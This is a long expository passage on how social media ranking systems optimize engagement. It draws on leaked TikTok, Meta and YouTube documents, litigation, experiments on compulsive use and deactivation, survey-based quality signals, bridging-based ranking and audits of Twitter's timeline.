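A ranking system can learn much more from an hour of short videos than from an hour of long ones, because the platform records how long a person watches each video. An hour fits six ten-minute videos, 120 half-minute videos or 450 eight-second videos. If every tenth video is something unfamiliar, the system can test 45 unfamiliar videos in an hour of eight-second videos, but fewer than one in an hour of ten-minute videos.

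The records are also easier to interpret. Someone who doesn't click on a thumbnail may never have noticed it, but a full-screen feed plays one video at a time, so a swipe after two seconds is a fairly clear rejection. Because swiping takes almost no effort or thought, it quickly produces data about what holds people's attention, but that data is a poor guide to what they would choose on reflection.

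Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, a New York Times column from December 2021, described an internal document that explained TikTok's ranking to employees without technical training. TikTok confirmed that the document was genuine, although a headline on Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times* points out that it had been circulating publicly for a year under a different name. Gizmodo reproduces its formula, which in the notation used earlier is

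score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

This appears to be a value function like the one for posts, with V for the weights and E for the expected viewing time. The company hasn't published the weights, so this example uses invented ones of 10 points for a like, 20 for a comment, 1 for a play, and 1 for each second of viewing.

| | P(like) | P(comment) | Expected seconds | P(play) | Score |
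|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking video | 0.10 | 0.005 | 12 | 0.9 | 14.0 |
| Clip that keeps postponing its ending | 0.02 | 0.005 | 22 | 0.9 | 23.2 |

The clip scores much higher, although viewers are five times as likely to like the cooking video. The cooking video would rank first only if TikTok valued a second of viewing at less than 0.08 points.

The formula has no term for what viewers say they value, but the document calls it "highly simplified" and says the real equation is much more complicated. Smith reports that the document lists four goals for the algorithm: "user value", "long-term user value", value to creators, and value to the platform. According to Gizmodo, it also describes adding daily active users as the "ultimate goal", which TikTok pursued by optimizing for retention and time spent.

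None of this mathematics was new. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document for the Times, called the system "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff" (quoted in FlowingData, 2021). He attributed TikTok's advantage to its enormous amount of data, its highly engaged users and a setting where people accept whatever the algorithm shows them. His explanation suggests that TikTok optimized more strongly mainly because it learned more per minute from each viewer.

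Shortness doesn't make a feed compulsive by itself. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a viewer who has had enough may still get hooked by three more items. Those items take 24 seconds to watch if each lasts eight seconds, and half an hour if each lasts ten minutes. Short video is worse for the viewer only if the number of unwanted items rises by a larger factor than their length falls. That could happen if a system with hundreds of observations an hour gets much better at choosing the item that will hook a particular viewer.

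### What the Kentucky complaint revealed

Evidence about TikTok's own research became public by accident. In October 2024, state officials sued TikTok after a long investigation by 14 attorneys general, and redacted the parts of their complaints that drew on confidential company material. Reporters at Kentucky Public Radio found that they could read the redacted text in Kentucky's complaint by copying and pasting it. A judge then sealed the document, but the station had already published excerpts. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) is based on NPR's review of all the redacted passages, about 30 pages.

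Most of the passages were summaries of TikTok's studies and messages rather than the documents themselves. Kentucky's lawyers, who were trying to win a case, therefore chose what to include and often how to describe it. A TikTok spokesman said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context", and pointed to safeguards such as default screen-time limits for minors.

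The best-known figure in the complaint is 260, the number of videos TikTok found it takes for someone to form a habit. Kentucky's lawyers argued that the user is then "likely to become addicted" and that this could happen in under 35 minutes, since a video can be as short as eight seconds. At 30 seconds each, however, 260 videos take more than two hours. The claim about addiction is also the state's inference, not a finding by TikTok. Allyn and colleagues don't report how TikTok defined a habit. If the company meant the point after which new users tended to keep coming back, the figure may partly reflect that people who already like the app watch more of it.

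The findings on TikTok's time-limit tool are better evidence because they come from an experiment. The tool prompted teenagers after 60 minutes of use in a day. Average daily use fell by 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes to about 107. According to the passage Louisville Public Media (2024) published, TikTok judged the tool by three "success metrics", the first of which was improving public trust through media coverage. A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent."

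Kentucky alleges that TikTok designed the tool to have little effect. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, and that an executive required the effect on the company's "core metrics" to be minimal. TikTok had presented the tool to the public as a limit, but if the state has described these documents fairly, the company treated a large reduction in use as a fault.

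TikTok's researchers also described a correlation between "compulsive usage" and anxiety, weaker memory and loss of empathy, which doesn't establish that the app caused these problems. According to another internal document, from 2019, on most engagement metrics, "the younger the user, the better the performance". A separate document, which says minors lack the "executive function" to control their screen time, suggests a possible reason. Higher engagement among younger users would then partly reflect their weaker self-control, and a company would be wrong to read it as a sign of a better product.

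One official reached a similar conclusion about TikTok Live, the app's live-streaming service. After an internal investigation found adults paying underage streamers to strip, the official wrote that "the content that gets the highest engagement may not be the content we want".

### Documents from Meta and YouTube

Meta's and YouTube's internal documents became public through a whistleblower and several lawsuits. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* describes many of the documents used in a 2026 trial in Los Angeles, in which a 20-year-old woman named Kaley sued both companies, saying their apps had harmed her as a child.

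| Document | Date | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Google memo on "viewer addiction" | Early 2010s | Kaley's lawyer showed it to the Los Angeles jury |
| Instagram research on "an addict's narrative" | By 2021 | Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave it to the Wall Street Journal |
| Project Mercury, a trial of leaving Facebook | 2020 | Lawyers for school districts described it in a November 2025 filing |
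| Instagram's target for daily minutes per user | 2023 | Court filings |
| Project MYST, a survey of teenagers and parents | 2023–24 | New Mexico's lawyers obtained it, and Kaley's lawyer also used it |

The Instagram research is the closest match to the definition of compulsive use. Teenagers told the company's researchers that they wished they could spend less time on the app but couldn't stop. The researchers described this as "an addict's narrative", which is not a diagnosis.

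For Project MYST, Meta and the University of Chicago surveyed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents. A Stanford psychiatrist who testified for New Mexico said that one in three teenagers and one in ten parents reported compulsive use of Meta's platforms, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *New Mexico's case against parent company of Facebook, Instagram enters third week*. The survey also found that time limits and parental supervision had little measurable effect on teenagers' compulsive use, though parents may impose limits after a child already has a problem, which would hide any benefit. Meta never published the study. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that he remembered only its name.

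Instagram had a target of 40 minutes a day per user in 2023 and planned to raise it to 46 by 2026. Time that a teenager was trying not to spend on the app counts toward such a target as much as time she wanted to spend there.

Meta ran an experiment on leaving Facebook, called Project Mercury, with the survey company Nielsen. People who stopped using the site for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents cited in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The school districts' lawyers allege that Meta then cancelled further work and blamed the results on the "existing media narrative" about the company. According to Carrier Management (2025), a staff member privately insisted the conclusions were valid.

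Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Horwitz, who reported the filing for Reuters, notes that the underlying documents weren't public and that Meta opposed unsealing them. He doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the improvements. The remark about the media may have been an excuse, but the problem is real. Participants know they have left Facebook, and if they have read that it makes people miserable, they may expect to feel better and answer accordingly.

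The Google memo is harder to assess. It contains the line "goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction", according to ArcaMax. It dates from when YouTube was moving from views to watch time, and its author may have used "addiction" loosely for a loyal audience. Goodrow denied in his testimony that YouTube aimed to hook viewers, but Kaley's lawyer told jurors that Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price, according to the Oman Observer's *Landmark social media addiction trial assumes* (2026). Some employees were blunter in their messages. One at Meta called Instagram "like a drug" and the staff "basically pushers", which is good evidence of what that employee thought but not of how many users had a problem.

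The plaintiff's lawyer chose which emails and studies to show the jury, as The Republic reported from the opening of the trial, and the defence also chose its evidence. YouTube's lawyer, Luis Li, said that Kaley had averaged 29 minutes a day on YouTube over five years, according to KSL NewsRadio. That average can include long periods of little use, and even steady light use can be compulsive. Li's more relevant point was that Kaley had said in pretrial testimony that she didn't consider herself an addict at the time, and that neither her father nor her therapist saw her as one (Claims Journal, *YouTube Lawyer Sees No Addiction From Half Hour of Videos*, 2026). Meta's lawyer told jurors that some researchers doubt social media addiction exists at all (Fortune, 2026). The jury found against both companies, which said they would appeal.

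### How much use people would rather avoid

Company documents can't show how much of people's use is compulsive, partly because lawyers chose most of the extracts. An experiment by independent researchers gives an estimate for adults. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 Americans with Android phones in 2020 and installed software that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other.

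The first treatment tested whether using the apps was habit-forming. For three weeks, participants earned $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Cutting back made it easier to keep using the apps less after the payments ended. Participants used them 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

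The second treatment tested self-control by letting people set daily time limits for each app. Once a limit ran out, the software blocked the app, in most cases until the next day with no way to override it. A person with perfect self-control would have no use for this feature. Yet 78% of the participants set limits that constrained them and kept them to the end without being paid to, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

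TikTok's prompt reduced use by only 1.4%. The comparison isn't exact, because TikTok's users were younger, the app was different, and the economists guided participants through choosing limits that matched their own ideal. But it suggests that time limits could work despite TikTok's weak result. A tool as effective as the economists' would have exceeded the 10% reduction at which, according to Kentucky, TikTok planned to rethink the design.

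Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate the effect of permanently eliminating self-control problems. The direct effect is the 22 minutes that the limits saved. Less use today also weakens the habit, which lowers the temptation tomorrow, so the total saving eventually reaches 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. This estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds, although most of the alternatives they tried gave a larger effect.

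For a company that ranks by time, this would mean that users would have chosen in advance not to spend nearly a third of the minutes it counts as success. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, so when a change raises average use by a few minutes, most of the increase could come from people who are already struggling.

The participants volunteered through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and their average age was 34. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, didn't include TikTok, and came before short video spread to most other platforms. It therefore can't show whether short video is more compulsive than what came before it. The paper discloses that Gentzkow has done litigation consulting for clients including Facebook.

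### Users who want everyone to leave

People can also be unhappy with an app even when they have no trouble controlling their use of it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to stay off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students' answers could determine real payments, which gave them a reason to be honest.

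| Who leaves | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user | Want to receive $55 | Want to receive $47 |
| The user, after other participating students have been offered money to leave | Want to receive $39 | Want to receive $37 |
| All participating students together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

By the usual measure, shown in the first row, TikTok is worth $55 to its users. This measure compares using TikTok with being off it while everyone else is on it. If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, using it along with everyone else is worth −$24, so being the only one without it must be worth −$79. The average user is therefore better off joining when everyone else has, but would prefer that nobody had it. Among active TikTok users, 60% would pay for everyone to leave, compared with 46% for Instagram.

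When the researchers asked why people kept using a platform they wished didn't exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out. Some students also mentioned entertainment, information or addiction. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that students can fall into this trap without any failure of self-control, because each is making the best choice available given what the others do. Similarly, the man who endorses his two hours a day might want to keep watching while his friends do, but still vote to abolish the app.

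The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, and the average value stayed clearly positive even when everyone would lose access. This suggests that the students weren't just expressing a dislike of technology companies or a wish to get everybody off their phones. Self-selection is a bigger limitation, since only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The students also had to imagine a campus-wide departure that they thought had only about a 45% chance of going ahead, although those who considered it more likely put an even lower value on the platforms.

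This experiment weakens a common defence of engagement and retention as proxies for the user's goals. If a student opens TikTok every day and would refuse $50 to stop, both facts suggest that the student values it highly.

### What happens when people leave

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger successor to Meta's abandoned study. Before the 2020 American election, researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults. They paid 27% of the participants to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest to do so for one week. Because both groups deactivated and knew the study was about deactivation, expectations should have affected them more equally than if one group had stayed on the platform.

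People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes tested. By comparison, an average psychological intervention improves emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

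These effects are small, consistent with the economists' earlier experiment. In that experiment, paying people to use less raised their overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, with no significant change in happiness, anxiety or depression. Compulsive use may therefore waste a good deal of people's time without making most of them much unhappier.

The trial also compared using Facebook and Instagram with using other apps more than with being offline. Participants who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it that way. Someone who replaced Instagram with TikTok would count as having left. Participants also left while nearly all their friends stayed, which the students in the TikTok experiment wanted to be paid to do. If missing out makes people unhappy, such a trial could understate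 the benefit of everyone leaving together.

Several authors worked for Meta, but the academics had final say over the analysis and text, and Meta couldn't block publication. The result was mildly unfavourable to Meta and similar in direction to what the school districts say Meta hid.

### The dispute over teenagers

Neither of these experiments included anyone under 18, so they can't settle whether social media harms adolescents, the question that most concerns courts and parents. Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that it does, citing several kinds of evidence, including company documents and surveys in which heavy users have a higher risk of depression. They also argue that studies reporting no relationship do show significant ones when the analysis focuses on girls, heavy use, and problems such as anxiety and depression.

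That argument deserves to be taken seriously, because if harm falls mainly on one group, an average over all teenagers will dilute it. It is most convincing when researchers name the group before looking at the data, since a search through enough subgroups will usually turn up an apparent effect. Causation could also run the other way. Meta and YouTube argued in Los Angeles that Kaley had turned to their apps to cope with troubles at home and at school, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. Project MYST found that teenagers who had been through family instability or bullying were especially prone to compulsive use. That fits the companies' account, but also the view that the apps do the most damage to children who are already vulnerable.

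Critics of the case for harm have objected to this reliance on correlations. Two of their essays from 2024, a review in Nature and an article by Candace Odgers in The Atlantic, have become court exhibits. *Declaration of Adam Sieff* (Sieff, 2024) lists the Atlantic article beside one from the opposing side. The strongest support for the critics' objection comes from the deactivation trial. When Allcott and colleagues applied the standard correlational methods to their own participants, the results differed from those of the experiment in unpredictable directions. Correlations can therefore mislead both sides, including people who cite studies that found no association.

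The causal evidence on people closest in age to teenagers leans towards some harm. An earlier study cited in the trial's paper found that college students' mental health worsened as Facebook reached their campuses in 2004 and 2005, before it had a news feed. In the trial itself, the Instagram effect appeared to come mainly from women aged 18 to 24, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Both findings concern young adults, and neither involves a feed of short videos.

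The size of the harm is more disputed than its direction. An index of young people's emotional state in the United States fell by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022, about nine times the average gain from leaving Instagram, though that gain was measured on a different index. Sceptics can reasonably conclude that Instagram explains little of the decline. Those who blame social media can answer that one person leaving for six weeks doesn't undo years of use or change how that person's friends spend their time. To test this, researchers would have to take whole schools or groups of friends off the apps together and follow them for much longer.

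## Surveys and quality signals as corrections

To help decide which posts to show, many platforms survey users about particular posts, or score posts for quality regardless of who is viewing them. They add the results to the value function alongside predicted clicks and comments. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using such item-level surveys. Experiments that pay people to leave an app can show whether it makes them less happy, but they don't give a platform a way to choose the next post.

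### From a few answers to everyone's feed

A platform can't ask everyone about everything, so a survey affects the ranking through several steps:

1. The platform takes a small random sample of the posts people see and asks a question about each, such as "Is this post worth your time?"
2. It stores each answer with what it knew about the post and the person.
3. A model learns to predict the answers from that information, much as other models learn to predict clicks.
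4. The model predicts an answer for every candidate post, including for users who have never seen a survey.
5. The value function gives the predicted answer a weight and includes it in the score.

*Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) describes the data behind Facebook's survey-based predictions. The company asked people to list their closest friends, then looked for patterns such as appearing in the same photos or checking in at the same places. To predict whether someone would find a link worthwhile, it used the type of post, who it came from and how much engagement it had received. The survey predictions therefore depend partly on engagement, and if people tend to approve of popular links, the model will partly reproduce the popularity ranking.

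One platform at the workshop said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, though some did better. A correlation of 0.2 means the predictions account for only 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in answers. If predictions and answers both follow a normal distribution, then of two random posts, the one with the higher prediction gets the better answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

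Even such a weak model is useful for ranking because a feed picks from many candidate posts. Under the same assumption, the post with the highest prediction out of 100 gets a survey answer 0.5 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.5 for a perfect model.

Inconsistent survey answers also limit the correlation. Someone may give a video three stars when tired and four the next morning, and no model can predict that. If people's answers to the same question on two occasions correlate at 0.5, a prediction that correlates at 0.2 with one answer correlates at about 0.28 with their stable opinions.

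Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some users or subjects than for others. A model could perform respectably on average while predicting opinions about cats well and opinions about politics badly.

### YouTube's satisfaction measures

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes how YouTube combined measures of engagement and satisfaction. For each of a few hundred candidate videos, the model predicts engagement (clicks and viewing time) and satisfaction (likes, dismissals and ratings).

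The simplest design puts all these predictions through one shared network. That can work badly when the tasks have little in common, because what helps to predict a click may get in the way of predicting a dismissal. YouTube instead used several small networks, called experts, and let each task mix their outputs in its own proportions:

prediction for task k = hₖ(gₖ₁ × f₁ + gₖ₂ × f₂ + … + gₖₙ × fₙ)

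Here f₁ to fₙ are the experts' outputs, the g terms are each expert's share of the mixture for task k (the shares add up to 1), and hₖ turns the mixture into a prediction. YouTube then combines the predictions by weighted multiplication, using weights that its engineers tune by hand. A small side network estimates how much a video's position on the page affects clicks, so that clicks caused by a prominent position aren't counted as a sign of appeal.

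In a live test, YouTube compared three models with a shared network that needed 3.7 million multiplications per prediction.

| Model | Multiplications | Time spent on recommended videos | Survey ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger shared network | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

Viewing time and ratings rose together in every version, so YouTube could improve prediction without trading one for the other. Much of the improvement in ratings came from using a larger network. Zhao and colleagues don't say how long the test ran.

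Cunningham and colleagues cite this work as an example of predicting survey answers. But Zhao and colleagues mention survey answers only as a way of judging the live test, although the "ratings" their model predicts may have come from surveys. Goodrow gives a clearer account in a later post on YouTube's blog, from 2021, where he says the company trains a model to predict everyone's survey responses and checks it against answers held back from training.

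YouTube surveys viewers, asking them to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. This removes some of the hours that people regret, but it still favors long videos because it counts minutes.

| Video | Average viewing | Chance of four or five stars | Valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes of jokes, half watched | 5 minutes | 40% | 2.0 |
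| One-minute lesson, fully watched | 1 minute | 90% | 0.9 |

The jokes would still rank first, although most of their viewers were not satisfied. YouTube doesn't publish how it weighs valued watch time against its other signals.

YouTube also needed a company-wide measure. According to a spokeswoman cited in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019), YouTube shifted its recommendations towards satisfaction in 2016, using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. The article's unnamed sources described two newer internal metrics. One was total time on YouTube, including time spent reading and posting comments. The other was "quality watch time", which would influence search results, advertising and creators' pay as well as recommendations. In April 2019, the company had not yet decided how to define quality.

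Satisfaction surveys alone couldn't define quality, because a channel's fans tend to rate it highly whatever it contains. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, pointed to Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had more than 30 likes for every dislike. A model that predicts each viewer's rating can keep such a video away from people who would hate it, but to avoid recommending it to anyone, YouTube needs a separate quality signal, like the one it uses for borderline videos.

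### Facebook's survey questions

Facebook began using "worth your time" answers to rank links in May 2019, and extended this to photos and videos in August. In a 15-day test in 2020, adding the predicted answers to the ranking of political content reduced views of misinformation by 12%, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Since the survey question doesn't mention accuracy, the result suggests that people often engage with false political posts they don't consider worthwhile.

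But "worth your time" sets a low standard. Workshop participants said that people rarely choose below four on a five-point scale, so the question doesn't separate somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones. YouTube once addressed this by offering mostly favorable options, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

*Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, April 2021) announced tests of more specific questions, including whether a post was inspirational and whether people wanted more or less of a topic. Engagement would remain one of many signals. Social Media Today reported that people completed "tens of thousands" of these feed surveys a day. More than two billion people used the feed, so even 100,000 surveys a day would have been only about one for every 20,000 users.

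Facebook also asked users whether a post was "good for the world" or "bad for the world". This changes the target from what the user values to what users think society needs. Some former employees have claimed that Facebook picked this question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey gave the company a more acceptable reason to demote posts it already wanted to demote, and the match is only weak evidence that the existing measures were right.

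*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes how Facebook tried to use the survey answers. Staff trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, then demoted those posts. The first version made objectionable content less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, the results were good except for the decrease in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach".

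The second version demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first had without reducing sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it. A spokesman said the company never made a change to the feed solely because of its effect on time spent.

That may be true, but the summary shows that the drop in sessions led the team to replace a version it otherwise liked. A rule like this limits what any correction can achieve, since the strongest versions fail whenever some of the engagement they remove doesn't come back during the test.

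### Early losses and later gains

Some of that engagement may come back later, as it did in the two long tests described earlier. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered by three months. Facebook's holdout group, whose ranking used fewer quality terms, had about 0.4% more impressions after one month but was less active after two years.

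The size of YouTube's recovery is uncertain. Goodrow's 2021 post gives only a 0.5% gain over two and a half months. That fits the earlier account if watch time swung by a full percentage point between the third week and the eleventh, which is a large movement for one ranking change. No figure for Facebook's later decline is public. *The Unbearably High Cost of Cutting Trust & Safety Corners* (Motyl and Ellingson, 2024) reports that in experiments of this kind at Meta, many users without the protections became less active or left, while those with the strongest protections became more active over time. Ellingson had led teams at Facebook, but their account also lacks figures.

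Sessions might not have recovered in the same way under Facebook's stronger "bad for the world" demotion. They measure retention, so the fall in sessions may have been a sign that some people liked the feed less. Roose and colleagues don't report how long the test lasted, and Facebook replaced the stronger demotion, so nobody found out whether sessions would have recovered.

Both reversals also concern quality signals, but there is less evidence about surveys. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, but others did not. The results depended on the survey's wording and on how the company defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

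### Approval from people who usually disagree

A platform can also look at who approves of a post. If people who usually disagree with each other all like it, their approval is less likely to come from loyalty to one side. Ranking by this kind of agreement is called bridging-based ranking.

In this hypothetical example, 80 people from one political group and 20 from another rate two posts.

| | Approval in the larger group | Approval in the smaller group | Approval among all 100 | Approval with the groups weighted equally |
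|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan attack | 95% | 25% | 81% | 60% |
| Explanation of a new law | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Counting approvals puts the attack first because it mostly reached people who agreed with it. Weighting the groups equally puts the explanation first.

Twitter used a version of this idea in Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, in which users write corrections to posts and other users rate them. The system doesn't need to know anyone's politics. It learns a position for each rater and each note from the pattern of ratings, using a model of this form:

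predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

If one side likes a note and the other doesn't, the last term explains most of the difference, so the note gets little credit for helpfulness. A note that both sides like gets more credit, and everyone sees the notes that get enough.

Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that people rated notes chosen this way as more helpful and that the notes did better at correcting false information. The second finding is stronger evidence, since the system already selects notes for their ratings. Facebook similarly found in 2020 that comments drawing engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality, with more helpful and respectful language. This was a correlation, though, and rating whether a note helps correct a claim is a different task from reacting to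 what appears in a feed.

Broad approval is also an imperfect sign of value. An accurate report of a party's corruption may anger that party's supporters, while a dog video pleases almost everyone. A feed that relied heavily on bridging could therefore lose some of its most important political reporting, and it would still promote a falsehood that both sides enjoyed.

### Inferring value from several signals

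Milli, Belli and Hardt, in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat value as something nobody can observe directly and try to infer it from several kinds of behaviour together. Their method needs one behaviour, called an anchor, whose meaning is fairly clear. On Twitter they used clicks on "see less often", since someone who clicks it on a tweet almost certainly didn't value that tweet. Few people click it, so not clicking is little evidence that someone did value the tweet.

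The anchor helps to interpret the other behaviours. Suppose people reply to 2% of all tweets but to 6% of those on which they press "see less often", and they like 5% of all tweets but only 0.5% of that same group. A like would then count as good evidence that a user values a tweet, and a reply as evidence against it. The method can thus learn that replies are often hostile without an engineer setting their weight by hand. It still depends on the anchor, and a designer who chose "share" instead would be defining value differently.

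Facebook got encouraging results from a simpler use of negative feedback. People gave negative feedback only about 0.5% as often as positive reactions, but a model could predict it for everyone. According to a 2022 internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, adding predicted dislikes to the ranking raised "worth your time" survey scores by 3.3% and the share of posts that people said led to useful political discussions by 4.3%. It also reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10%. The survey was a partly independent check on the change because the model had learned from clicks on buttons such as the X on each post.

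### Why corrections often do little

Survey predictions can be well calibrated and still have little effect on a feed, because a calibrated model with weak information predicts ratings close to the average. If actual ratings have a standard deviation of one star and their correlation with the predictions is 0.2, the predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.2 stars. About 95% of videos then get a prediction within 0.4 stars of the average.

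A company can truthfully say that it ranks by surveys while giving them too little weight to change the order of most posts. Suppose one video has 10 points from predicted engagement and a predicted survey rating of 3.8 stars, and another has 9 points and 4.2 stars. If each star adds one point, the first video wins by 13.8 to 13.2. The second wins only if each star adds more than 2.5 points.

Facebook's response to the 2020 American election shows how much the weight given to a quality signal matters. The company had long scored publishers for "news ecosystem quality", but according to Roose and colleagues, the scores typically played a minor role. A few days after the vote, Zuckerberg agreed to give the scores more weight. CNN, The New York Times and NPR became much more visible, while highly partisan pages became less visible. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed", but Guy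 Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, said there had never been a plan to make the change permanent.

Survey answers can also misrepresent the audience. The platform chooses whom to ask at random, but not everyone answers, and people who hate surveys or are about to close the app may be missing from the data. Bergen and Shaw report that groups of viewers have coordinated dislikes and negative survey answers to sabotage videos. Random sampling makes this harder to do with surveys than with dislikes, because users can't choose to receive a survey.

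A survey-trained model can also become outdated when creators learn which posts it rates highly. Gupta's examples of inspirational posts were a quote about community and a photograph of a national park. Suppose 80% of people approve of such quotes while they are rare. The ranking promotes them, creators produce thousands more, and approval falls to 40% as people tire of them. A model trained on last month's answers would keep promoting them. The platform can correct this by surveying people continually and retraining the model, but it should look closely at the posts with the highest predictions, because a model can be accurate on average across a random sample and still overrate the few posts ranked first.

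New surveys won't help if the answers themselves are misleading. Creators could learn to make videos that people feel they ought to approve of, which would raise both predicted and actual survey scores. Detecting this requires other evidence, such as users' deliberate choices.

Broader surveys are not sensitive enough for routine checks. Facebook's switch to meaningful social interactions was one of its largest ranking changes, yet in a 2018 holdout test it raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by only 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people that year found no difference in general well-being. Most ranking changes are much smaller, so a company could make its feed slightly worse many times without seeing a clear effect on either measure.

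### Surveys and language models in 2025 and 2026

Meta still says it uses "worth your time" surveys to predict what people will find worthwhile, but it doesn't say how much the surveys affect ranking. X has moved further towards ranking by behaviour alone. Its ranking model uses the same kind of neural network as its language model, Grok, but X trains it to predict the fifteen actions described earlier, not to judge whether a post is any good.

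Language models could make that kind of judgement much cheaper. In 2019, Reza Zadeh, who ran a video-analysis company, told Bergen and Shaw that software could find every video about the moon landing but struggled to tell which ones denied it. A current language model can usually tell from a transcript whether a video does. Workshop participants expected such models to label posts faster and more cheaply than paid raters, but thought people should stay involved in decisions about individual posts.

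The model's score would be a quality signal, however detailed its reasoning, because it would reflect the instructions the company wrote. It wouldn't show whether a particular user was glad to have seen the post. Publishers could also run drafts through a similar model and rewrite them until the score rose, as they already can with predicted clicks.

Language models might also help users state their preferences directly, by letting them type "less celebrity news" instead of searching through settings. Few people may do this, since on most platforms at most a few percent of users touch any ranking control apart from following accounts. However, one platform increased participation as much as tenfold by making its controls easier to find.

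Companies can also weaken their corrections. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), by researchers in Poland and California, found that Facebook had suppressed low-quality news sources especially strongly in those years. After the company reversed its policy in 2025, reactions to news rose, most of all for low-quality sources. This conflicts with Facebook's internal finding, described earlier, that its broad demotion of sensitive topics hurt established publishers more than less trusted ones. The two analyses used different measures and classified outlets differently, so both could be accurate. Reactions don't show whether people thought the extra news was worth their time.

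## Experiments that change the ranking

Reactions and survey scores collected under one ranking don't show what people would have seen, or how they would have felt, under another. Outside researchers have therefore begun to compare rankings directly. In an audit, they record which posts each of two rankings would show the same person at the same moment. Because the person and the accounts they follow are the same, any consistent difference in the posts comes from the ranking. But an audit can't show how either feed would affect the person over time. Researchers can measure those effects with a field experiment, which works like a platform's own A/B test.

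Neither design shows what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. As in a holdout, the participants' friends and the people whose posts they read still respond to the old ranking.

### The tweets that Twitter's ranking chose

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter with 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline while hiding the page from view. At the same time, the researchers downloaded the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered the tweet political, they also rated its slant,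 any hostility towards the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

The table shows the differences between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a difference of 0.47 puts the average ranked tweet at about the 68th percentile of the chronological tweets.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
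| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | not asked | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | not asked | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

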